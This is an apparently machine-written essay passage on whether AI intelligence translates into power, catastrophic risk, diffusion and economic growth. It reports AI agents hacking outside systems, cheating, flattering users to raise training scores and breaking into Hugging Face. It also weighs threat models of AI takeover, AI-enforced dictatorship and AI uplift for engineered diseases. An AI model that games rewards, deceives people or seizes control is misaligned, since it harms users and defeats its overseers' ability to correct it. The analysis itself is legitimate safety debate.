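The argument from amount depends on the claim that equal amounts have equal effects, though people who use the argument rarely state it. The claim isn't obvious even for energy, which engineers can measure exactly. A joule from coal is the same as a joule from petrol, but petrol made aeroplanes practical and coal did not, because a steam engine with its boiler and water was too heavy. We have no such unit for intelligence, and *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Notes from the Circus, 2026) objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in quantities at all.

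The claim that a civilisation's abilities grow with its intelligence also leaves open how fast they grow. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats a related question as the key issue, which is how much more intelligence people or machines gain when they use intelligence to produce more of it. In July 2026, the economist Noah Smith gave a reason to expect modest effects in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*. An AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed, yet America had slightly more long-distance lorry drivers than ten years before. Smith describes two possible explanations, that laws, institutions and other bottlenecks hold AI back, or that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. A third is that AI had so far added a great deal of intelligence to a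 few kinds of work and little to the rest.

Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* cites an example from the technologist Ramez Naam. At the chip company Intel, hundreds of engineers and their computers design faster chips, which speed up the computers that help design the next chips. If it doesn't matter what supplies the intelligence, Intel has been a self-improving superintelligence for decades, yet computing has grown steadily rather than explosively. The comparison is fair, but Intel could speed up only the computers' share of the work. An AGI could also take over the engineers' share, which has always been limited by the speed of human thought.

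### The same work from three kinds of machine

To test whether equal amounts of intelligence have equal effects, suppose a country gains the equivalent of a million researchers working at human speed. It could get them in several ways.

Emulated brains would be simulations of particular people. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and run a model of its cells on a computer, which nobody can yet do with a human brain. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what a society of these emulations would be like. He expects most of them to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and a typical one to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain.

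Language-model agents already exist. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, which let it work through a task in many steps. Today's agents fall short of AGI, so the example uses hypothetical, better ones.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer Eric Drexler, describes another possibility, in which a large collection of narrow services could together do everything an AGI could. One service would translate, another would design circuits and another would test the designs. Some would do AI research and so produce new services. No single system would have an AGI's range or any goal beyond its current task.

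| | Emulated brains | Language-model agents | Narrow services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost at the start | Scanning a brain and learning to simulate it | One very large training run | Developing a service for each task |
| What a copy has | One person's skills, memories and attachments | Everything the model learned in training | Skill at one task |
| Goals | Those of the person scanned | Roughly what training rewarded | To finish the task |
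| Who directs the work | Employers, if the emulations agree | The company that runs the model | Whoever connects the services |
| Skills | The full human range | Very uneven | Strong at one task, absent elsewhere |

Some of the consequences would be the same in all three cases. A drug trial takes just as long no matter who designed it. A human translator has to compete on pay with the cheapest machine that translates equally well, whether or not that machine is a simulated person. Hanson expects the wages of emulations to fall to roughly the cost of running them, because an employer can always make another copy. Once chips were no longer scarce, the same pressure would hold down the price of agents.

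The price of the million researchers would vary enormously with the machine that runs them. In the hypothetical company with 5.8 million language-model workers, each worker used 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain at the level of individual neurons firing would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that including its chemistry would take much more. The chips that could run the 5.8 million workers could simulate only about 120 brains at the level of neurons firing. Simulating a million brains would take more than 8,000 times as many chips. The argument from amount covers what happens once a country has a given amount of intelligence, but whether anyone can afford that amount depends on the machine.

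Copying also changes what a given number of minds can do. If each reviewer misses a certain kind of error 10 per cent of the time, three people working independently will all miss it only once in a thousand cases. Three copies of one model that always fail on the same designs will miss it once in ten. Real copies don't behave identically, because their instructions and random choices differ, but they share many blind spots. A million copies of one mind are less useful than a million different people for checking work or looking for unusual ideas, though they may be easier to coordinate. Emulations of a few hundred people would have some of the same weakness.

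The workers' goals would probably matter most to politics. A million emulated people would remember families and have opinions about their employer. They could strike, and many of us would think they deserved wages and votes. Language-model agents raise some of the same questions, since nobody knows whether they have experiences, but they don't have a human past. Drexler's services would have nothing to strike for. A government might get the same number of scientific papers from a million of any of these workers, but face a civil-rights movement only if they were emulated people.

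Drexler hoped that services would keep people in charge, because people would decide which ones to connect and for what purpose. But a programmer could write a planning service that calls all the others, which would be hard to distinguish from an agent. Companies also have a commercial reason to build agents, since waiting for a person to approve every step slows the work down. So far they have mostly built agents, and the best-known AI results of 2026 came from swarms of them.

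Uneven skills make it hard to say when two suppliers provide the same amount of intelligence. If a job needs ten skills and an AI has nine of them, the work a million AIs can do is still limited by the number of people who have the tenth. Emulations would have all ten, so they could replace a whole laboratory even if AIs with the same total score on a broad test could not.

### Intelligence and power

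In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object to a different step in the argument, the one from intelligence to what anyone can do with it. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal doesn't play it down. But they reject treating AI as something like a separate species. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have gained it through knowledge and tools while their brains hardly changed. Power also depends on resources and permission. An AI that knows how to run a bank can't run one until somebody gives it capital, accounts and a licence. So people could let AI become much more capable and still limit what it controls.

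The usual reply, which Yudkowsky made about guns and money, is that intelligence helps to acquire both resources and permission. A clever adviser earns money and trust, and a clever hacker can act without permission.

The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had no army and very little money, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and persuaded Einstein to sign it. The letter helped start a programme that eventually cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at once. Szilard's intelligence had helped obtain more resources than any individual could command. But the scientists who made the weapon possible had very little say over its use. By the summer of 1945 Szilard and many colleagues opposed dropping the bomb on Japanese cities without warning, and the government did so anyway.

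Szilard also had to convince people who could have ignored him. An AI in his position might be more persuasive and could write to every official at once, but this would work only on people who are open to persuasion. It would get further if its owners had already connected it to bank accounts, factories and computer networks, and every company that uses agents for real work has to make connections like these. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting the power of a capable AI is possible in principle, but the limits cost money for as long as they stay in place.

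Their distinction is least reassuring about the AI's owners. A large company or a government already has capital, licences and staff. If it is short of skilled people, a million artificial workers would add to its power at once, and the AI itself would not have to acquire anything.

### Acemoglu and Gans on distorted intelligence

Acemoglu (2026) doubts that the AI companies are producing the right kind of intelligence. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, he asks why agents at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside systems, and he blames the way the companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. The scores measure things like user approval, engagement, finished tasks and benchmark results. A model can raise them by doing good work, but also by cheating, flattering the user or sounding certain when it is wrong.

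Acemoglu also suspects that trying to make one model do everything makes this worse. Companies train the same model for coding, then legal work, then mathematics, and each round changes parameters that the other skills depend on. He thinks the result may be a "brittle house of cards" that malfunctions more as people demand more from it. He compares it to a car with a superb engine but broken steering and brakes, where others see a supercar that wants to take the wheel. He admits that the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure. Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026) reports that he called their capabilities clearly real in an earlier post on X.

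If he is right, counting AI workers overstates how much useful intelligence they supply. Suppose an agent finishes twenty tasks a day and fakes one of them. If nobody knows which one, a person has to check all twenty. At fifteen minutes each, that takes five hours, most of a working day, however fast the agent wrote. A faster way of checking, such as Lean provides in mathematics, would save most of that time.

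The economist Joshua Gans replied in October in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026). He agrees that people choose what a model is trained to pursue and that their choices can be bad. But he rejects the dichotomy between superintelligence and distorted intelligence, and describes the recent cases as "super AND distorted". He compares them to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues making paperclips to a disastrous extreme. That AI is dangerous because it's extremely capable and has the wrong goal.

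Gans seems right that a system can be both, and the car in Acemoglu's own analogy has a very good engine. More distinctively, Acemoglu predicts that further training will make models less reliable, which would limit how much they can do. Researchers could test this by checking whether training a model for one job makes it worse at others. If models instead keep getting better at everything while still cheating, both the amount of intelligence and the harm that a wrong goal can cause will keep rising.

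Acemoglu and Gans also disagree about the remedy. Acemoglu would train and use AI for well-defined fields and design measures of success for each. This would move the industry towards something like Drexler's services. Gans calls this putting "walls on use" and thinks it would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, because we have learned to live with people and all their distortions.

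That comparison leaves out copying. A dishonest accountant can ruin one firm, but a fault in a popular model is present in every firm that uses it and may surface in all of them in the same week. Gans's approach suits mistakes that a company can survive and learn from, such as a bad legal brief, much better than a mistake that kills many people the first time it happens.

### Which catastrophes need superhuman ability?

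If large numbers of human-level AIs could cause a catastrophe, we can't take much comfort in the view that machines will never think better than people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists dangers that include AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, ways of concentrating power, and value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes nearly impossible to change. The table sorts these by how much ability they seem to require, and lists cyberattacks and two kinds of weapon separately.

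| Threat | Would human-level skill in large numbers be enough? | What ability far above ours would add |
|---|---|---|
| Mass cyberattacks | Yes | Attacks that no expert could recognise |
| Engineered diseases | Probably, if people who want to kill can get expert help | More dangerous designs and fewer failed attempts |
| A dictatorship that needs few human helpers | Yes | Better prediction of opposition |
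| Value lock-in | Probably, if copies enforce the rules | Fewer weaknesses for opponents to use |
| AI takeover of one government | Possibly | A much better chance of success |
| AI takeover of the world | Doubtful | Perhaps the main requirement |
| Weapons based on unknown science | No, or only after long research | The ability to invent them quickly |

The entries are judgements, but some evidence supports the first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked fast and in large numbers, but apparently had no more insight than skilled human hackers.

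Smith worries most about engineered diseases. Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, compare the human body to computer code, because both have weaknesses an attacker can exploit. Natural viruses and bacteria kill us as a side effect of reproducing, but a person with AI's help could design one to kill. Smith argues that the AI doesn't need goals of its own, because plenty of people are willing to ask it for a deadly pathogen.

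Even an AI no better than a human expert could greatly increase this danger. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly disease if they could, and one in 100,000 has the skill. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both the desire and the skill in a world of eight billion is 0.008, so most likely there is nobody. If an AI gave everyone the skill, there would be 800 such people. The true numbers are unknown, and an attacker would still need equipment, materials and practice at laboratory work, so far fewer than 800 would succeed. But the whole increase comes from giving more people a skill that some already have. Defenders would get expert help too, and whether that is enough depends on how quickly they can detect a disease and produce vaccines.

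Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. When the Berlin Wall fell, the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, not counting informers, to watch 16 million people. The hypothetical company with 5.8 million human-level AI workers could assign one to every three East Germans. These workers would not have to be geniuses, and if training had made them obedient, they would not refuse to act against a crowd because a relative was in it. Dictatorships often change when the dictator dies and his successors want something else, but AIs don't grow old, so a ruler could leave them with instructions to preserve the system.

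It is less clear whether human-level AIs could take power for themselves. A few thousand soldiers have often overthrown a government without being cleverer than its defenders. AIs would have the advantage of numbers and speed, but they would depend on data centres, power stations and repair crews, most of which people control. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about one in two if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. But he has in mind billions of AIs that are much more capable than humans, with advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons (Christiano and Wiblin). His estimate therefore doesn't tell us how dangerous a large population of human-level AIs would be.

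### Smith's doubt about the intelligence explosion

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (20 November 2026), Smith doubts that it matters how AI becomes highly capable. People who fear an intelligence explosion expect AI to improve itself faster and faster until it is suddenly far beyond us. Smith thinks this is the wrong thing to argue about, for two reasons.

If AI can start an explosion once it is good enough, slowing its progress would only delay the explosion. Halving the pace would move the date from 2032 to 2037, for example, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith doesn't believe anyone could achieve one. He also thinks AI safety research would fall behind as soon as an explosion began, so people would have no control over the outcome.

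His other reason is that steady progress may be just as dangerous. AI went from failing at simple addition to the Navier–Stokes proof in three years, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) argues that a sudden explosion is unlikely. In a preface to it, Smith remained agnostic but predicted that the AI of 2040 would look godlike either way.

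Steady progress can also have sudden effects. Smith points out that firms usually adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, so its contribution to productivity in a particular place comes quickly and soon ends. Misuse could follow a similar pattern. An AI that can guide an amateur through nine-tenths of a dangerous project may cause no deaths, while a slightly better one may cause many.

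In the same month, Christiano gave reasons to care about the pace, though he wasn't answering Smith. The blogger thezvi (2026) summarises his case in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano fears that people would lose control of AI during a rapid explosion. Stopping by then would have serious drawbacks, partly because the companies' security is too weak, and somebody could steal a powerful model that its makers were holding back. He also doubts that the companies' methods of assessing risk would let them notice the trouble in time. He therefore wants to pause progress on the most advanced AI now, while companies improve their security and safety research.

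The few years that Smith dismisses could be enough for some of this work. Guarding a model against theft is a difficult but ordinary engineering problem, and two extra years would help with it even if nobody learned how to control a superintelligence. Smith's objection is stronger against the hope that a delay alone would solve the problem of control, because solving it depends on discoveries nobody can schedule.

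An explosion would also make small leads matter more. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the possibility that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, in which case those three months would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. If the century were compressed into one year, they would equal 25 years, roughly the time between the biplanes of 1918 and the first jet fighters. The leader might not be able to manufacture new equipment in the three months before its rival caught up. But software doesn't have to be manufactured, so an explosion could give one company or government a decisive advantage in cyberattacks, even if steady progress would eventually have brought everyone to the same level.

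## Will AI spread as slowly as electricity did?

An AI company can give millions of customers a new model in an afternoon, but the customers then have to find uses for it, learn when to trust it and rearrange their work around it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect this to take decades. They call AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. They think it could eventually do most cognitive tasks, just as machines now do far more physical work than people.

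Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but it wouldn't have signalled their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. They also intend the word "normal" as advice. Benefits and harms arise when people use AI, so people have many chances to influence both, however quickly the models improve.

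### From a model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" for new AI methods and "innovation" for the products companies build with them. Diffusion comes after both. In slides for a World Bank talk on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the later adaptation of organisations and laws. A different factor limits the speed of each stage.

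| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A large language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Trials with professionals | Unreliable results |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys | Learning, worries about safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs |

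A high score at one stage can therefore be a poor predictor of success at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

AI spreads most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The company Epic sold hospitals a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

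Safety also slows innovation when a product has to learn from real use. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could collect better data, but this took more than twenty years because companies couldn't let unsafe cars drive freely on public roads.

The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them in twenty hours at the wheel. It concludes that self-driving cars have taken twenty years because current AI needs so much data, and that this could change. It is probably right about learning, but people would still want proof that the cars were safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so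 a company must test its cars over hundreds of millions of miles to show that they have fewer, however quickly they learned.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for a related problem, in which an AI may be able to do a task but not dependably enough for anyone to hand it over. Suppose two agents each process 98 per cent of a firm's invoices correctly. If one fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, the firm can send those to a clerk, but if the other fails unpredictably, someone has to check every invoice it processes. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

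### How factories took up electric motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American factories worked before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

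Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883. In 1889 their motors provided a little over 15,000 horsepower, about a quarter of 1 per cent of all the power that drove their machines. The economic historian David (1990) found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that motors still supplied less than 5 per cent in 1899, when only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light.

| Year | Electric share of factory power |
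|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% |
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Productivity growth took even longer to speed up. David and Wright (2003) calculate in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that for about thirty years American manufacturers' output grew less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital they used. Then, between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5 per cent a year faster, and nearly every branch of industry improved.

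Factory owners gained little at first because most only replaced the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one electric motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but its workers made cloth the same way as before.

The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through the factory without doubling back. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. The walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so new factories could be light, single-storey buildings.

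Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electricity. Their old factories still worked, and replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity from power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Engineers and architects also had to work out new layouts for each kind of factory, as David explains in a passage quoted in Pethokoukis's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

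David and Wright attribute the productivity growth of the 1920s only partly to electricity. The First World War and later new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial workers' hourly pay, relative to prices, rose to between 50 and 70 per cent above its level a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a stronger reason to save labour and keep experienced staff. The forty-year delay therefore depended partly on wages, the price of power and the age of factories, so a different technology in a different economy could spread faster.

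### Why AI could spread faster

Most offices already have the computers they need to use AI, so firms don't have to wait for a building to wear out before they adopt it. But they may still give every clerk a chatbot and keep the same forms, meetings and approvals, much as the mill in Taftville replaced only its engine.

AI could also do some of the reorganising itself. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI that writes software can connect itself to a firm's old databases and draft new procedures. Today AI companies use people for much of this work. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. If an AI could do these engineers' work, it could help thousands of customers at once. Better AI would then speed up adoption as well as invention.

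*AI 2027* stresses that AI is easy to fit into existing work because it resembles a person. A lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal, without asking anyone's permission. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. We can't judge how fast medicine is changing from such different results unless we know exactly what each survey counted.

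The *AI 2027* team also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace. The team cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces, and cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The argument is strong when applied to power, since a ministry that uses AI well can gain an advantage even while most of the country ignores the technology. It is weaker when applied to living standards, because patients at a cautious hospital gain little when a different hospital changes how it works.

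An AI that acts as a worker could add more to the economy than one that people use as a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used AI. Even if they used it for half of all working hours, the same gain per hour would raise output by only 12.5 per cent. An AI worker isn't limited in this way, because it adds hours of work that no person has to supply.

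But new employees also need time to become useful. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm. Within a firm, one AI could pass on what it had learned to all the others, but copying would help less between firms, since a bank won't want its competitors to learn how it judges a loan.

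### What both sides accept

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. This is a higher standard than matching a well-educated adult. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if somebody built and deployed it within ten years.

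So Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that an artificial worker of this kind would escape the usual delays, but they doubt that a company could build one in a laboratory. They think AI would have to learn from long use in the world, so slow diffusion would also delay strong AGI. *AI 2027* predicts that companies will reach strong AGI sooner by using AI to automate AI research. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI must spread widely before it can become such a worker.

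Both sides also expected that AI probably still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof makes that forecast look far too cautious. The proof is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's account of learning, because a computer can check a proof without anyone using it at work. Both sides also said they wouldn't be surprised if AI in 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

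Other critics reject the label "normal" itself. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens stresses that superintelligent AI may bring enormous changes, and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The label would mislead if it referred to the size of the eventual effects, since a change that takes fifty years can still transform almost everything. But Narayanan and Kapoor use the word mainly for how the change happens, and they decline to predict what comes after the world they describe.

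### People as supervisors

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, which includes deciding what it should do and checking that it does. They compare this to factory work, which was once mostly manual labour and now involves a lot of machine monitoring. They suggest regular audits, strict limits on what each AI can access, actions that people can reverse, and automatic stops when something goes wrong. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that would lose most of the benefit of automation, and the person would either start approving everything unread or lose business to a less careful competitor.

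Some jobs have proved harder to automate than their best-known task. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be due to anything radiologists are known to do better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Besides driving, truck drivers inspect the vehicle, secure the load and deal with customers, all of which would be harder to automate than motorway driving.

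A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, raises the most serious objection. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains, and it isn't clear what work they would move to once machines can do that too, since supervising AI is also brain work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that for at least fifty years people will do many jobs better than the best AI, but this is a forecast and doesn't follow from slow diffusion.

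Even if people remain better supervisors than AI, there may be few supervising jobs. Suppose a clerk takes an hour to handle an insurance claim and six minutes to check one that an AI has handled. One clerk can then do the work of ten. The firm would keep all its clerks only if it had ten times as many claims or found other work for the clerks. Demand has sometimes grown that much when a product became cheap, as it did for cotton cloth in the industrial revolution, but easier claims processing won't lead people to have ten times as many car accidents.

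Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will want human control because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. The self-driving car company Waymo was careful and did well, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and closed. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has a counterexample. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly, and then millions of people went back to using it. Customers and regulators punish a company more reliably when its car hits someone than when its chatbot embarrasses it.

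### What the adoption figures show

Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because their view is about how people use AI. Adoption data therefore test it better than benchmark scores do.

The share of US businesses using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, according to Census Bureau surveys cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50 per cent in early 2031, a little over eight years after the release of ChatGPT. Electric motors took about 36 years from their first use in a factory to supply half of factory power.

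But this comparison overstates AI's spread. A business that uses a chatbot once to write an advertisement counts as a user, whereas the electricity figures measured how much of the work electric motors did. A closer equivalent would be the share of working hours in which people use AI, which was at most 3.5 per cent in August 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT appeared. It has probably risen a good deal since. The census figures suggest that AI is spreading faster than electricity did, but they also show that more than three-quarters of American businesses weren't using it in mid-2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a capable technology easily overcomes such barriers.

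ChatGPT's user numbers look more like a sudden change. It gained 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object to a popular chart that compares this growth with that of social networks, which are of little use until one's friends join, and of Netflix, which required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. But that slowdown didn't last. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports 700 million weekly users by July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults.

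Those users sent 18 billion messages a week, or fewer than four a day each, and more than 70 per cent of the messages were unrelated to work. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. The number of users is therefore evidence of rapid adoption, but how they used ChatGPT in 2025 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

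*AI 2027* suggests looking at what customers are willing to pay. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and by August 2026 The Business Times put it above $40 billion. Few companies have grown so fast at that size. This growth is the best evidence against a simple repeat of electrification, because customers don't usually double their spending on something they hardly use. Revenue doesn't measure how widely the benefits have spread, though, since a few software companies might account for much of the growth.

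Large firms are adopting agents quickly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were extending their use of agents across the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on their company's earnings stayed at 37 per cent. Similarly, coding activity has risen without a matching rise in software releases.

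We would expect flat earnings if most firms had added AI without reorganizing their work, as factories once bought electric motors but kept their old drive shafts. Earnings could also stay flat if AI helps every firm about equally. Narayanan and Kapoor point to legal services, where both sides in a dispute can use AI to write more and neither gains. In other industries, competition may force firms to pass their savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit. McKinsey's figure fits slow diffusion better than sudden transformation, but it doesn't show whether AI has failed to save these firms money or whether they couldn't keep what they saved.

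## Could AI raise growth more than the industrial revolution did?

Total output measures a technology's effect better than company earnings do, because it also reflects the savings that firms pass on to their customers. American output per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Railways, electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time, and none of them permanently raised the rate. If AI is like them, it may only sustain that rate.

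Growth looks much less steady over a longer period. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). People who expect explosive growth from AI think growth could speed up enormously again.

### Two million years of world output

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided history into periods in which output doubled at a constant pace. He used estimates that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population figures. People in early societies mostly lived close to subsistence, so total output rose with population. Hanson's preferred version of the model, which he revised in 2000, has three periods.

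| Mode of growth | When it took over | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | about 2020 | 6.3 years |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson's curve models an old and a new economy growing side by side. In 2000 world output was doubling about every 15 years, and he expected the doubling time to fall towards 6.3 years as the industrial mode took over.

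Output doubled about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If a new mode of growth sped up doubling by a similar factor, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes that the evidence "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

The word "weakly" is justified, because two jumps are a tiny sample, and Hanson gets a third only by comparing hunting with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, which isn't economic output. He also fitted a different curve with four modes, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. With that curve, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years.

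Growth since 2000 hasn't matched the three-mode version either. That version implied that growth would by now be well on its way to 11 or 12 per cent a year, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, longer than the 15-year doubling time Hanson started from. The three-mode curve had also done poorly in Hanson's own test, which used only data up to 1900. It predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, while the four-mode curve predicted a 35-fold rise. The actual rise was 37-fold.

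Roodman, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treats the same history as one continuous acceleration. In the simplest form of his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

If B is zero, the growth rate stays the same as output rises. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output makes growth 46 per cent faster, and the next doubling takes 68 per cent as long. If one doubling took 20 years, the next would take under 14 and the one after that about 9. These times shrink so fast that output would become infinite in about 63 years. In Roodman's full model, which includes random shocks, the median date for infinite output is 2047.

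Roodman doesn't believe output can become infinite, which would break the laws of physics. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population in November 2026 was a little over eight billion. Roodman's curve has also begun to diverge from the data. For it to reach infinity in 2047 without random shocks, the world economy would have had to grow by about 6.5 per cent in 2019, and it grew by less than half that. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could speed up sharply or collapse.

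The early data are too poor to settle which curve is right. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel traced one widely used set of figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepts that growth rose around the industrial revolution but thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a trend that began with farming. Christiano replied in the comments that the more reliable figures, from 1500 onwards, show growth rising continuously, and that a model with separate growth modes fits them badly even though it has more adjustable parameters. He conceded that the estimates for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to support his view.

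In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Roodman was open to the idea that growth speeds up in bursts, since his own model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. But he pointed out that growth in bursts can also become explosive if each burst arrives sooner and is faster than the last, as in Hanson's account.

Philippon (2023) offers a third reading of the record in *Additive Growth*, finding that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year rather than by equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent when it reaches 200. The yearly amount went up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts also fit this pattern better than the usual exponential one. On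 this view, AI could raise the yearly amount again, but that would not be explosive growth.

### How ideas depend on people

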